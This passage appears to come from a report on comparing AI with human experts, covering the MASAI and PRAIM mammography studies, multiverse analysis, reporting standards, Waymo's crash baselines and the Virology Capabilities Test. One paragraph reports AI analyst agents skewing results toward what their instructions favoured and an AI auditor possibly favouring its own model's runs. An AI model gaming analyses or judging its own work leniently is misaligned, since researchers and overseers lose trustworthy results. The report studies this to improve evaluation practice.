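The Swedish trial MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) shows what a margin set in advance can do. In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues describe the design. After each woman's scan, a computer randomly assigned her to either standard double reading or reading with Transpara, the program also used in Lehnen and colleagues' German study. Transpara gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read each scan that scored 1 to 9, and two read each scan that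 scored 10. The program also marked suspicious spots on scans that scored 8 or more.

In MASAI, radiologists made every decision to call a woman back, so the trial tests whether they do as well with AI and less reading as they do without it. It can't show that AI alone reads scans better than radiologists.

The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds after a scan has seemed clear. The researchers accepted up to 20% more of them in the AI group because the AI would save so much reading. They calculated that they needed 100,000 women, and planned a safety check at 80,000. They could stop the trial then if the AI group's detection rate had fallen to 3 cancers per 1,000 women. The rate was 6.1, compared with 5.1 with double reading, so the trial continued. Radiologists had done 44% fewer readings in the AI group.

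*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results. The group sizes come from The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*.

| | Radiologists with AI | Double reading without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
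| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The AI group had 0.88 times as many interval cancers as the other group, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The upper end is below the 20% margin (1.20), so AI-supported reading was non-inferior. The rates imply about 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other. By a standard approximation, two more in the AI group would have pushed the interval past the margin. With a 10% margin, AI-supported reading would not have met the test for non-inferiority.

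The researchers published the 20% margin in their plan years before anyone counted the interval cancers, so they can't have picked it to fit the result. Critics can still argue that 20% is too generous.

The confidence interval also includes 1, so MASAI does not show that AI reduces interval cancers. Sensitivity was significantly higher with AI (p = 0.031), but it was a secondary outcome, and it counts every cancer found at screening, including slow-growing ones that might never have caused harm.

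### Models change faster than protocols

MASAI enrolled its last woman in December 2022 and published its main result in January 2026. It tested version 1.7 of Transpara, which is not the version a hospital would buy today. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared version 1.7 with version 2.1 on past scans. Version 2.1 gave the top risk score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1%, but did no better on interval cancers (44.5% against 45.0%).

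Lång and colleagues stored the trial's mammograms so that they can run later versions of the AI on them. Such a rerun could fully test a claim about AI alone, provided that the images have not leaked into the new version's training data. It would only partly answer MASAI's own question, because it would show which scans the new version would score 10 but not what radiologists would have done after seeing the score.

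A plan can also register a rule for software updates instead of a single version. One such rule is to use whichever version is on sale on a given date and allow no changes after that. PRAIM, a German study of a different program, let the software change as it would in ordinary use.

### PRAIM

PRAIM was much larger than MASAI but had no random assignment. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, followed 461,818 women at 12 German screening sites. Two radiologists read every mammogram, and each chose for each scan whether to use an AI-supported viewer from the company Vara. If at least one of them used it, the scan counted in the AI group. Vara updated the software ten times during the study and the AI models behind it three times.

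During data collection, radiologists said in feedback sessions that their choice of viewer often depended on the AI's result, which they had already seen. The software tagged scans it classified as clearly normal, and the tag was visible in the list of scans to read. Some radiologists read the tagged scans quickly in the AI viewer and then switched to their old software for the rest, partly because it let them zoom in on all four images at once.

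The AI group therefore received too many easy scans. Over the whole study, radiologists found 45 cancers among the 262,055 scans tagged normal and 2,836 among the other 199,763. Normal scans made up 59% of the AI group and 53% of the control group. At those cancer rates, this difference would make the AI group's detection rate about 13% lower than the control group's even if the software had no effect.

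Eisemann and colleagues dropped their original analysis plan and looked for a method to correct the bias. They simulated data with a known effect, tried several methods on it, and kept the only one that recovered the right answer with enough statistical power. The method, overlap weighting, estimates the probability that a given pair of radiologists would use AI on a scan with a given tag. It then gives the most weight to scans that could easily have ended up in either group.

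Suppose a pair of radiologists uses the AI viewer for 90 of every 100 normal scans. Each of those 90 gets a weight of 0.1, and each of the other 10 gets 0.9, so the scans with AI and the scans without it each count as 9. A pair that uses AI half the time contributes 25 to each side. Pairs that always or never use AI contribute nothing, because they have no scans on the other side to compare.

| | With AI | Without AI | Difference |
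|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 women, uncorrected | 6.4 | 6.0 | +8% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women, corrected | 6.7 | 5.7 | +17.6% |
| Women called back per 1,000, uncorrected | 44.5 | 38.4 | +16% |
| Women called back per 1,000, corrected | 37.4 | 38.3 | −2.5% |

Eisemann and colleagues had set a margin of 10% for both outcomes. The uncorrected callback rate was 16% higher with AI, which would have failed, but the corrected interval, from −6.5% to +1.7%, was well within the margin.

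Radiologists tended to use AI on easy scans, but that can't explain the fall in callbacks, since it should have made the AI group's uncorrected rate look lower, not higher. The likelier cause is that the radiologists who used AI most also called more women back. The correction removes such differences between pairs because it compares each pair mainly with itself.

A simple comparison of the published counts supports the finding on detection. Among scans that the AI had not tagged as normal, radiologists found 15.7 cancers per 1,000 in the AI group and 12.5 in the control group. The result also held when Eisemann and colleagues adjusted for individual readers instead of pairs (+19.0%), and a test with a fake intervention correctly found almost no effect (+0.8%). They published the change of plan, the reasons for it, the code and the anonymised data.

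This was a good reason to depart from a registered plan, because it came from how radiologists behaved and not from a disappointing result. The estimate still depends on the correction capturing everything that influenced the radiologists' choices, and at least one of the researchers worked for Vara. MASAI needed no such correction because its radiologists rolled a die before each session to decide which group's scans to read.

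### Running every reasonable analysis

A pre-registered plan tests one combination of choices. Bell and Kampman compare the choices to a branching tree and note that a pre-registered conclusion covers only "a single leaf". Another reasonable combination might give a different answer, as the 29 teams that analyzed the football data found.

Multiverse analysis, which Sara Steegen and colleagues introduced in 2016, also runs the reasonable analyses that a single analysis leaves out. *Modeling the Machine Learning Multiverse* (Bell, Kampman and colleagues, 2022) describes how Steegen's team re-examined a contentious study that linked women's political preferences to their menstrual cycle and relationship status. The team listed each decision in the original analysis, added the reasonable alternatives and ran every combination. The result depended heavily on the definition of "single".

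A specification curve displays such results from lowest to highest and marks the choices that produced each one, which makes it easy to see whether one choice separates the wins from the losses.

Suppose an AI system reads a set of scans and is right on 78% of them when checked against biopsy, or 82% when checked against a panel's labels. On the same two standards, the average expert scores 74% and 80%, the best expert 83% and 84%, and a second panel that pools its members' answers 81% and 86%. The analyst could declare a winner on any lead, or only on a lead of more than 3 points. Three comparison groups, two reference standards and two margins give twelve verdicts.

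| AI compared with | Source of the right answers | AI's lead, in points | Verdict, margin 0 | Verdict, margin 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best expert | Biopsy | −5 | Expert | Expert |
| Pooled panel | Panel's labels | −4 | Panel | Panel |
| Pooled panel | Biopsy | −3 | Panel | Level |
| Best expert | Panel's labels | −2 | Expert | Level |
| Average expert | Panel's labels | +2 | AI | Level |
| Average expert | Biopsy | +4 | AI | AI |

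The AI wins three of the twelve verdicts, the human experts win six, and three are level. This does not mean that the AI has a 25% chance of being better. All three of its wins are against the average expert, and it never leads the best expert or the panel. The reference standard and the margin affect only how clear each lead is. Two people who disagree about this system are therefore disagreeing about whom it should have to beat, which further analysis of the same scans cannot settle.

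The example treats the scores as exact. If there were 400 scans, and only the AI was right on 56 and only a typical expert was right on 40, the AI would lead by 4 percentage points. The 95% interval would run from about −1 to 9, so even the AI's best result would be uncertain.

A plan also has to state which claim the margin is for, because the margin's direction affects the result. If the claim is only that the AI is no more than 3 points worse, it holds in four of the six rows.

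### Padding

Anyone who builds a multiverse can skew it by adding weak options. Suppose the analyst in the example adds medical students, who score 65% and 72%, and members of the public, who score 50% and 55%. The AI wins all eight of the new verdicts, so it now wins 11 of 20, a majority, although its results against the experts have not changed. A critic could skew the count the other way by adding several versions of the panel.

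To keep added options from distorting the findings, analysts can justify every option before seeing any result and report the conclusions for each choice separately, along with the overall share of analyses that support the claim. Adding medical students as a comparison group would then not change the results reported for experts.

Some choices have no short list of options. Bell and colleagues studied a dispute over which of two standard methods, Adam or SGD, is better for training neural networks. The answer depended on the learning rate, which controls the size of each training step and can take any value. They tested 96 combinations of settings and used a statistical model to estimate the results for settings in between. SGD did better across a wide middle range of learning rates, and Adam did better below about 0.001. Earlier critics of the claim that SGD is better had needed only one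 setting where its advantage disappeared. One such setting refutes the claim that SGD always wins, but it is weak evidence about which method is usually better. Finding one expert who beats an AI system is similarly limited evidence.

### AI agents as analysts

Many-analyst studies once took years of human work. AI agents now make them cheap, which helps honest analysts and dishonest ones alike.

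When Bertran and colleagues varied the instructions to their AI analysts, telling them that the hypothesis was plausible rather than implausible changed the results only modestly, but telling them to look for support had a much larger effect. Even in the dataset where instructions mattered least, analysts openly encouraged to fish for significance reported support for the hypothesis 34 percentage points more often than those told that it was implausible.

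The AI auditor that screened out invalid runs rejected more than half of those told to look for support and about a fifth of the others, but the results of the surviving runs still leaned towards the answer their instructions favoured. A check for errors can't remove this bias, because each surviving analysis is defensible on its own. Bertran and colleagues therefore want researchers to publish their prompts along with their code and data. The auditor was Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the four models tested, and it rejected a smaller share of that model's runs (18%) than of any other's. Sonnet's work may have been better, or the auditor may have favoured its own style.

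In *When AI Analysts Disagree* (Gao and Xiao, 2026), 150 AI agents tested the same six hypotheses about trading in a US share fund. They disagreed mostly because of a few identifiable choices. On trading volume, for example, 95% of the variation came from whether an agent counted dollars or shares. Written reviews by other AI agents barely narrowed the spread of results. Showing the agents the five top-rated reports narrowed it a great deal, but largely because the agents copied them. Agreement among AI analysts is therefore weak evidence that they are right.

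Gao and Xiao then built a system to address the padding problem. One agent lists the possible choices in a published paper, and a second rejects the invalid ones before anyone calculates a result. A third runs all the remaining combinations, and a fourth checks the work. They applied the system to ten published studies, mostly about information systems and finance. Each paper took hours of computing and cost tens of dollars. The system reproduced every paper's original estimates. In at least eight of the ten, however, the main finding kept its direction and statistical significance in fewer than half of the valid analyses. In three, the system judged the paper's own main choice invalid.

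An AI agent made those judgments of validity, and they are harder for outsiders to check because Gao and Xiao withhold the papers' names to protect the original researchers. Still, a similar system could very cheaply examine a claim that AI beats experts if it had the AI's and the experts' answers to each case. But researchers rarely release such data, as Nagendran and colleagues found in medical imaging.

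Multiverses also change how people read a result. In *Agentic Path Maps*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues (2026) showed 48 people AI-generated analyses of a question. Those who saw a single analysis with an extreme result relied on it too heavily and rarely thought of specific alternatives. Those who saw several reached conclusions closer to the middle of the range. Showing nine analyses instead of three added little. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues also warn that poorly justified alternatives can hide a real effect.

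### Good plans for poor comparisons

Pre-registration cannot fix a weak baseline. The developers of the 2015 Atari program compared it with one tester who had practised for two hours. Registering that comparison in advance would not have made it a better guide to how well people can play. A multiverse analysis that included only that tester would have had the same flaw, however many ways it combined the scores.

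Bad baselines are easiest to fix before the study begins. Under a system called registered reports, which Bell and Kampman recommend to machine learning researchers, a journal's reviewers judge the question and methods before the experiments are run, and the journal agrees to publish whatever the result. A reviewer can then ask for stronger experts, or for doctors to be allowed textbooks, while the study can still be changed. Rivals could also write the plan together. Good Judgment and the Forecasting Research Institute disagree about whether AI matches superforecasters. If they jointly registered the questions, deadlines and scoring rules for a contest, the loser would have little to dispute.

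Researchers can also combine the two methods by registering several comparisons. ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study, tested AI as an independent reader of mammograms, a design closer to a contest between AI and radiologists than MASAI's. Its protocol, *Image analysis with artificial intelligence to increase precision in breast cancer screening* (2022), lists the alternative combinations of readers to analyse. In one comparison, as summarised by Eisemann and colleagues, a radiologist paired with AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists and called back 4% fewer women.

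## Which standards exist, and what should policy require?

Several checklists now exist for comparing AI systems with people. Nearly all are voluntary, and most call for researchers to disclose their choices but don't specify which ones to make.

### Checklists for human baselines

*Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency* (Wei, Paskov and colleagues, 2025) contains the broadest checklist, which covers tests that compare people with foundation models, the general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. The checklist condenses recommendations for designing, running and reporting a human baseline, drawn from a review of research on AI evaluation and on measurement theory, the study of whether a score reflects the ability it stands for.

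They then applied the checklist to 115 published baselines and concluded that current methods are neither rigorous enough nor well enough documented to reliably measure the difference between people and models, although developers often claim "super-human" performance. Their advice covers design as well as reporting, so it goes further than most standards, but it is voluntary.

*HumanVQA* (2026), a newer audit, examined the reports behind 101 tests of models that answer questions about images. Only 49 gave a human baseline, and 47 of those gave a score. Only one of the 49 stated how long people had to answer, and only one stated the resolution of their screens. Time limits can reverse a result, as happened in METR's machine learning tasks, but readers of the other 48 baselines can't tell how long people had.

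*STREAM (ChemBio)*, the reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, asks developers to describe what resources the human participants could use and how their test differed from the AI's. A developer with no human baseline should explain why one would be inappropriate or infeasible, and offer another reference point, such as expert judgment. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checked three leading developers' reports from spring 2025 against the standard and found noticeable gaps. It suggests that developers could close many of them with little effort by copying one another's best practices.

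### Medical and government standards

Medical journals have long used reporting guidelines, and several of these guidelines now have versions for AI. STARD-AI covers studies of diagnostic accuracy, TRIPOD+AI covers models that predict a patient's diagnosis or outcome, and CONSORT-AI covers randomised trials. CLAIM (Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging) covers studies that use AI on medical scans.

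Governments have published less guidance. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has issued guidance on reader studies for software that helps radiologists find disease. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) says in its 2023 risk management framework that anyone replacing human work with AI needs some baseline, and that such baselines are hard to standardise because AI systems and people do tasks differently. The European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI asks developers of the most capable models to report how the models' scores compare with human baselines, where applicable.

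| Standard | Which of the four choices it fixes | What it asks researchers to report | Does it bind anyone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues' checklist | None, but it recommends good practice | How they designed and ran the baseline | No |
| STREAM | None | The people, their conditions and their scores | No |
| CLAIM | None | The reference standard, the measures and any comparison with radiologists | Only where a journal insists |
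| STARD-AI and TRIPOD+AI | None | The patients, the reference standard or outcome, and the measures | Only where a journal insists |
| CONSORT-AI | None | The planned outcomes, the AI version and how people worked with it | Only where a journal insists |
| FDA guidance on reader studies | Part of the comparison: the same readers with and without the software | The readers, cases, reference standard and analysis plan | Not in itself, but developers need the agency's permission to sell |
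| NIST framework | None | Nothing specific about human baselines | No |
| EU code of practice | None | How scores compare with human baselines | Only signatories, who can use it to show that they comply with the EU's binding AI Act |

The FDA comes closest to specifying which comparison to make, but its study design measures how much the software helps radiologists. A positive result doesn't show that the software reads scans better than they do.

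No standard in the table sets a margin or specifies whether a system must beat the average expert, the best one or a panel. A single rule would fit badly because the right choice depends on whom the system would replace. But without one, a developer can comply fully while choosing the weakest comparison it can defend.

O'Shea and colleagues reviewed 186 cancer-imaging studies and found that the median study satisfied 40% of the CLAIM items that applied to it.

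| What the study did | Share of the 186 studies |
|---|---|
| Defined the reference standard | 25% |
| Explained why it chose that standard | 3% |
| Reported how much the people who labelled the images varied | 18% |
| Calculated how many cases it needed | 1% |
| Used a definitive standard, such as tissue or follow-up | 50% |

The last row shows that many studies used a sound reference standard but did not define it properly, so their practice was better than their reporting. Most of the studies came out before CLAIM existed, so the 40% is better evidence of how much a checklist could add than of how often researchers ignore one. Later studies did only slightly better.

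The audit also shows how a checklist can build in a preference. O'Shea and colleagues gave credit for the comparison with human readers only if the study used radiologists who specialised in the relevant field. A study that used general radiologists failed the item, even if general radiologists would read those scans in practice.

A journal's endorsement of a reporting standard doesn't guarantee that its papers comply. The five medical journals in the COMPare audit all endorsed CONSORT, the standard that CONSORT-AI extends. CONSORT asks authors to report the outcomes they had planned, but most of the trials that COMPare checked had discrepancies between planned and reported outcomes.

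### How Waymo builds its human baseline

Policymakers already use comparisons between AI and people to decide whether to allow driverless cars on the road. Waymo, a driverless taxi company, reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody in the driver's seat by the end of June 2026. They were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, and human drivers in the same areas would have been in 3.77. That is 82% fewer, or about 841 fewer crashes over the same distance.

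Waymo's crash rate comes from reports it must file with the federal government. The human crash rate is an estimate that Waymo's researchers build in four steps.

1. They count the passenger vehicles in police-reported injury crashes in the counties where Waymo operates. They leave out freeways, because the comparison covers only surface streets.
2. They divide by the miles that people drove on the same kinds of road. They count vehicles, not crashes, because the average crash involves 1.8 vehicles. In 2022 the United States had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles. Setting Waymo's vehicles against the number of human crashes would make people look almost twice as safe as they are.
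3. They correct for crashes that nobody reports to the police. A federal study estimates that 32% of injury crashes go unreported. Dividing the reported number by 0.68 raises it by 47%.
4. They adjust for where Waymo drives. Dense neighbourhoods have more crashes per mile, so a neighbourhood counts for more if Waymo's cars spend more of their miles there.

Without the third step, the human rate would be about 2.6 and Waymo's lead would shrink only from 82% to 74%.

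The fourth can reverse a result. Suppose people have eight injury crashes per million miles downtown and two in the suburbs, and do 20% of their driving downtown. Their overall rate is 3.2. A robotaxi company that does 70% of its driving downtown and has a rate of 4 looks 25% worse than people. But people who split their driving the same way would have a rate of 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 2 = 6.2, so the company is 35% better.

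Waymo lists factors that it can't adjust for. Crash rates are higher late at night, but the data on human driving are annual averages and don't show the time of day. Under-reporting may also differ from city to city. Waymo makes no correction for under-reporting of crashes that cause serious injuries or set off an airbag, which probably makes human drivers look a little safer than they are. Waymo's lead over human drivers is 95% for serious-injury crashes and 82% for airbag crashes.

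These methods follow the RAVE checklist (Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation), which Waymo says is becoming an international standard. According to *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026), researchers using RAVE should align crash outcomes with miles driven and account for geography, road type and operating conditions. RAVE therefore specifies the comparison more fully than the medical checklists do. Waymo also publishes the data behind its figures, so outsiders can repeat the calculation.

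### What independent researchers found

The most thorough outside check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by US insurers. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compared about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 with 222 billion miles driven by humans. Teoh and Kidd had co-written the RAVE checklist with Waymo staff, but they handled under-reporting differently.

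Waymo has to report even minor scrapes that a private driver would never mention to the police. Teoh and colleagues therefore read the description of each crash and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it, ignoring the car's expensive sensors and the company name on its side. They answered yes, maybe or no, and included the maybes in their crash count. Their published tables show how much their results depend on that choice.

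| Waymo crashes that count | Number | Per million miles | Compared with human drivers' 4.06 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All driverless crashes on public roads that Waymo reported | 372 | 7.4 | 83% more |
| Those that a reasonable person would or might have reported | 64 | 1.28 | 68% fewer |
| Only those that a reasonable person would have reported | 25 | 0.50 | 88% fewer |

The first row is unfair to Waymo because nobody counts the equivalent scrapes by human drivers. The second row is the IIHS's published result, and its choice to include the uncertain cases worked against Waymo.

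Waymo also did better on injury crashes in both analyses, although their human baselines were very different.

| | Waymo's analysis: human rate per million miles | Waymo's analysis: Waymo's lead | IIHS analysis: human rate per million miles | IIHS analysis: Waymo's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.95 | 71% | 1.33 | 81% |
| San Francisco | 6.71 | 90% | 1.27 | 76% |
| Los Angeles | 2.49 | 65% | 1.73 | 77% |
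| All locations | 3.77 | 82% | 1.49 | 81% |

In San Francisco, Waymo's human rate is more than five times the IIHS's. The IIHS used the whole urban area, which includes Oakland, and didn't correct for unreported crashes, while Waymo weighted its rate towards the streets its cars use most. The two rates also cover different periods. The rate for Waymo's cars is lower in the IIHS analysis too, 0.28 against 0.67 overall, because the IIHS left out injuries too slight for most people to report. The close agreement on the last row is therefore partly a coincidence. The IIHS figures for single cities are also based on only two to seven Waymo crashes each.

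A critic could compare Waymo's higher crash rate with the IIHS's lower human rate. This is unfair to Waymo, because its rate includes minor injuries and the human rate mostly doesn't, but Waymo still comes out 55% ahead. The analyst's choices change the size of Waymo's lead, but even this one doesn't reverse it.

The IIHS counted crashes of every severity and found that Waymo's crash rate was 35% lower than human drivers' in San Francisco and 76% lower in Phoenix. In Austin it was 3% higher, but that figure is based on two crashes. Teoh and colleagues pooled the miles from all the cities, which could mislead if Waymo drove mostly in safer ones. Weighting each city's human rate by Waymo's mileage there reduces Waymo's overall advantage only from 68% to 67%, so pooling made little difference.

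Driverless cars have a lead over human drivers on injuries partly because they are often empty. A human-driven car always has at least one person in it, but 31 of the 64 Waymo cars in the IIHS crashes had nobody inside. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) measured the effect in crashes that met a minimum severity, using reports from several driverless car companies. Someone was hurt in 28% of the driverless crashes and 66% of the human ones. Among driverless cars with passengers, the share was 44%. Occupancy therefore accounted for about 42% of the gap, though cars with passengers may also take different routes at different times. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and that its lead on airbag crashes is just as large.

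Jang also found a problem with relying on crash descriptions written by the companies. An AI model that read them identified only 7 of the 26 crashes in which the recorded point of contact showed that the driverless car had hit the other vehicle. The IIHS relied on the same kind of descriptions for its finding that Waymo's cars rear-end others 91% less often than people do. Human readers may be less easily misled than the model, and Jang's main estimate, which doesn't use the descriptions, also shows driverless cars hitting others from behind far less often.

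*We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026) cites several academics who were unconvinced that they are. Henry Liu of the University of Michigan said that Waymo's cars had mostly driven on slow city streets, while people often drive on faster roads. Leaving freeways out of the human data addresses part of this objection. But nearly half of the Waymo crashes in the IIHS study happened where the speed limit was 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8% of the human crashes. The IIHS could not correct for this because nobody has data on human mileage at each speed limit.

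Phil Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University, argued that companies should "reset the odometer" after a major software update. Waymo pools all its miles because smaller samples would be less precise. That is a good reason, but the pooled average is weak evidence of how a version released last week performs.

There isn't yet enough data to tell whether Waymo's cars cause fewer deaths than human drivers. Matthew Raifman of the University of California, Berkeley, pointed out that Waymo had been involved in two fatal crashes in about 127 million miles, while Americans drive around 80 million miles per death. Waymo's rate is higher, although it was not directly responsible for either crash. But cars exactly as safe as the average American driver would be expected to have 1.6 deaths in 127 million miles, and would have two or more about 47% of the time. Koopman estimates that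 a clear comparison needs around two billion miles. Waymo agrees that it has too few miles to compare deaths alone.

A report from Hunter College and the advocacy group Open Plans changed the comparison group to professional drivers. Open Plans' *Robotaxis in New York City Could Spike Congestion* warns that robotaxis may have more serious crashes than the city's for-hire drivers. Gothamist, a New York news site, puts Waymo's rate at 1.5 times that of the for-hire drivers, but also notes that the researchers have cited discrepancies in the city's crash data. The report compares Waymo's cars in other cities with drivers in New York, so differences between the cities could explain some of the gap.

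The comparison also rests on very few crashes. A third of the report's case is one crash in San Francisco, in which a speeding Tesla hit a line of stopped cars and one of them bumped an empty Waymo (Miller, 2026, *Are Waymos Really More Dangerous?*). Including this crash is defensible, because Waymo's own figures also count crashes regardless of fault. But a rate that depends so heavily on one crash is too uncertain to show that professional drivers are safer.

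A proper comparison with professional drivers would still be worth making, because robotaxis compete with them directly. Waymo says that no public data cover professional drivers' crashes and mileage well enough. It does cite a study, written with the insurer Swiss Re, in which Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers in general. Against a tougher comparison group, drivers of recent cars, which tend to have better safety features, it had 90% fewer.

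Teoh and colleagues also warn that a car isn't "safe" just because it crashes less often than human drivers. The human average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. A city deciding whether to admit Waymo's cars needs to know what would happen if they replaced typical driving, and comparing their crash rate with that average shows this. The comparison doesn't show that the cars drive as well as a sober, attentive person.

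None of this applies to other companies. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* explains that companies must report crashes but not the miles they drive, and that only Waymo publishes enough mileage data for a comparison. Nobody can therefore calculate the other companies' crash rates.

### The Virology Capabilities Test

The second case concerns a dangerous capability. The Virology Capabilities Test (2025) measures how well AI models answer practical questions about laboratory work with viruses. Expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialties, while the best model, OpenAI's o3, scored 43.8%.

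Matching the questions to the experts makes this a stronger human baseline than most. Unlike the generalist physicians who competed with Microsoft's diagnosis system, the virologists did not have to answer outside their own fields. However, each expert answers a different set of questions, while a model usually answers all of them. If the experts' sets are harder than the rest, comparing the two averages favors the model. It is fairer to compare each expert's score with the model's score on the same questions.

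The marking rule widens the gap between experts and the model. Questions ask which of several statements are true, and an answer earns credit only if it is right about all of them. Suppose a question has five statements, and an expert judges each correctly 74% of the time and a model 85% of the time. If mistakes on different statements are independent, the expert gets 0.74⁵ = 22% of questions entirely right and the model gets 0.85⁵ = 44%. "Twice as good as experts" would be a misleading summary of this result, because the model's lead on individual statements is only 11 points.

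Developers now use the test to judge how risky a new model might be. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) left out 172 of the test's 279 questions because they require images, and warns that its results don't describe performance on the whole test. The virologists' 22.1% is not a proper baseline for the other 107, because it doesn't show how the experts would have done on those alone. The report says the human score on a companion test about dangerous pathogens likewise comes from questions matched to each expert.

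The report also states that the test leaves out explicitly hazardous material and measures relevant knowledge, not the ability to carry out an attack from start to finish. A model that beats virologists on the test may still be little help to someone without a laboratory or practical skill. A high score is a reason for further tests and precautions, but it doesn't by itself show how dangerous the model is.

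### Which mistake costs more

With Waymo, the more harmful mistake is overstating the benefit. If a regulator accepts an 82% reduction and the cars are really worse than people, passengers and pedestrians get hurt. With the virology test, it is understating the danger, because a developer might wrongly conclude that a model knows less than experts and release it without safeguards. Analyst choices that make the AI look worse are therefore cautious for Waymo but reckless for the virology test.

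| Choice | Cautious when AI may bring a benefit | Cautious when AI may bring a danger |
|---|---|---|
| People | The people whom the system would replace, and stronger ones | Novices whom the system could help, as well as experts |
| Conditions | People have their usual tools, and the system has only what it would have in use | The system has good tools, skilled prompting and several attempts |
| Marking | Doubtful cases count against the system | Doubtful cases count in the system's favour |
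| Verdict | The whole confidence interval shows the system ahead | The whole confidence interval stays below the level that would cause concern |

Suppose a model answers 36 of 100 questions correctly, experts average 40%, and the developer has decided to add safeguards to any model that reaches the experts' level. The 95% interval for the model's score runs from about 27% to 45%. This result doesn't show that the model is better than experts, so it couldn't support a claim of benefit. But the model may still match experts, so the developer should not treat it as safe, or release it on the grounds that the difference isn't statistically significant.

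Requiring a stronger panel of experts protects the public from exaggerated claims about medical AI, but it could do harm here. A model could lose to nine pooled virologists and still give a novice far more help than any other source available to them. For this decision, it is more useful to compare novices who have the model with novices who have only a search engine.

How much doubt a regulator should tolerate depends on which mistake would be worse, and by how much. If missing a real danger is 20 times as bad as taking an unnecessary precaution, the precaution is worth taking whenever the chance of danger exceeds 1/21, or about 5%. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%.

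Caution has drawbacks in both cases. Keeping safer cars off the road means more people are hurt in crashes those cars would have avoided. Waymo cites a RAND study that found introducing slightly better-than-human cars early would prevent more harm than waiting for much better ones. Safeguards on a harmless model make it less useful to legitimate virologists.

Harm also depends on the total amount of driving, which Zipper argues robotaxis could increase. At Waymo's crash rates, however, its cars would have to drive about 5.6 miles for every human mile they replaced before total injury crashes increased.

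### What a regulator could ask for

A regulator could ask for six things before relying on a claim that an AI system is better than people.

| Request | Reason | Cost and delay |
|---|---|---|
| A comparison with the people or service that the system would replace, or for a dangerous ability, with the people it could help | Changing the comparison group changed the PI-CAI verdict | Recruiting 40 experts for eight hours each at $150 an hour would cost $48,000 and might take a few months |
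| A margin and marking rules that the developer registers before the test | An analyst who sets them later can choose the verdict | Little money and perhaps a few weeks, but a badly chosen margin is awkward to change |
| Answers to each case, or crash-by-crash records, for an independent analyst | Outsiders can then try other reasonable analyses | Privacy checks or secure access, since virology questions can't all be public. The IIHS published its analysis 19 months after its data ended |
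| The number of opportunities for failure, such as miles driven by month and place | Counts of failures alone can't show a rate | Small, because companies should already have the figures |
| A trial or monitored use under ordinary conditions | Laboratory results often fail to carry over | Years for rare outcomes. MASAI published its main result three years after enrolling its last participant |
| A new test after a major update | An old result may not describe the new version | Days to weeks for stored cases, and much longer where the outcome is rare |

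Waymo could meet the last request fairly easily. If an updated car still had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, two million miles of driving would have about an 85% chance of showing that its rate was below the human rate of 3.77. Waymo drives millions of miles a week, though some injuries become known only later. Showing the same for deaths would take years, so a company that updates its software every few months would never finish before the next update.

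A regulator therefore can't demand every item before every decision. It could require every developer to supply the cheap ones, such as registered rules and mileage data. Developers could supply the expensive ones later, while their systems run under limits. For example, driverless cars could be confined to a few cities, or a model could run with safeguards until its developer has finished testing it. A developer who wants wider permission would then have a reason to pay for the better evidence.
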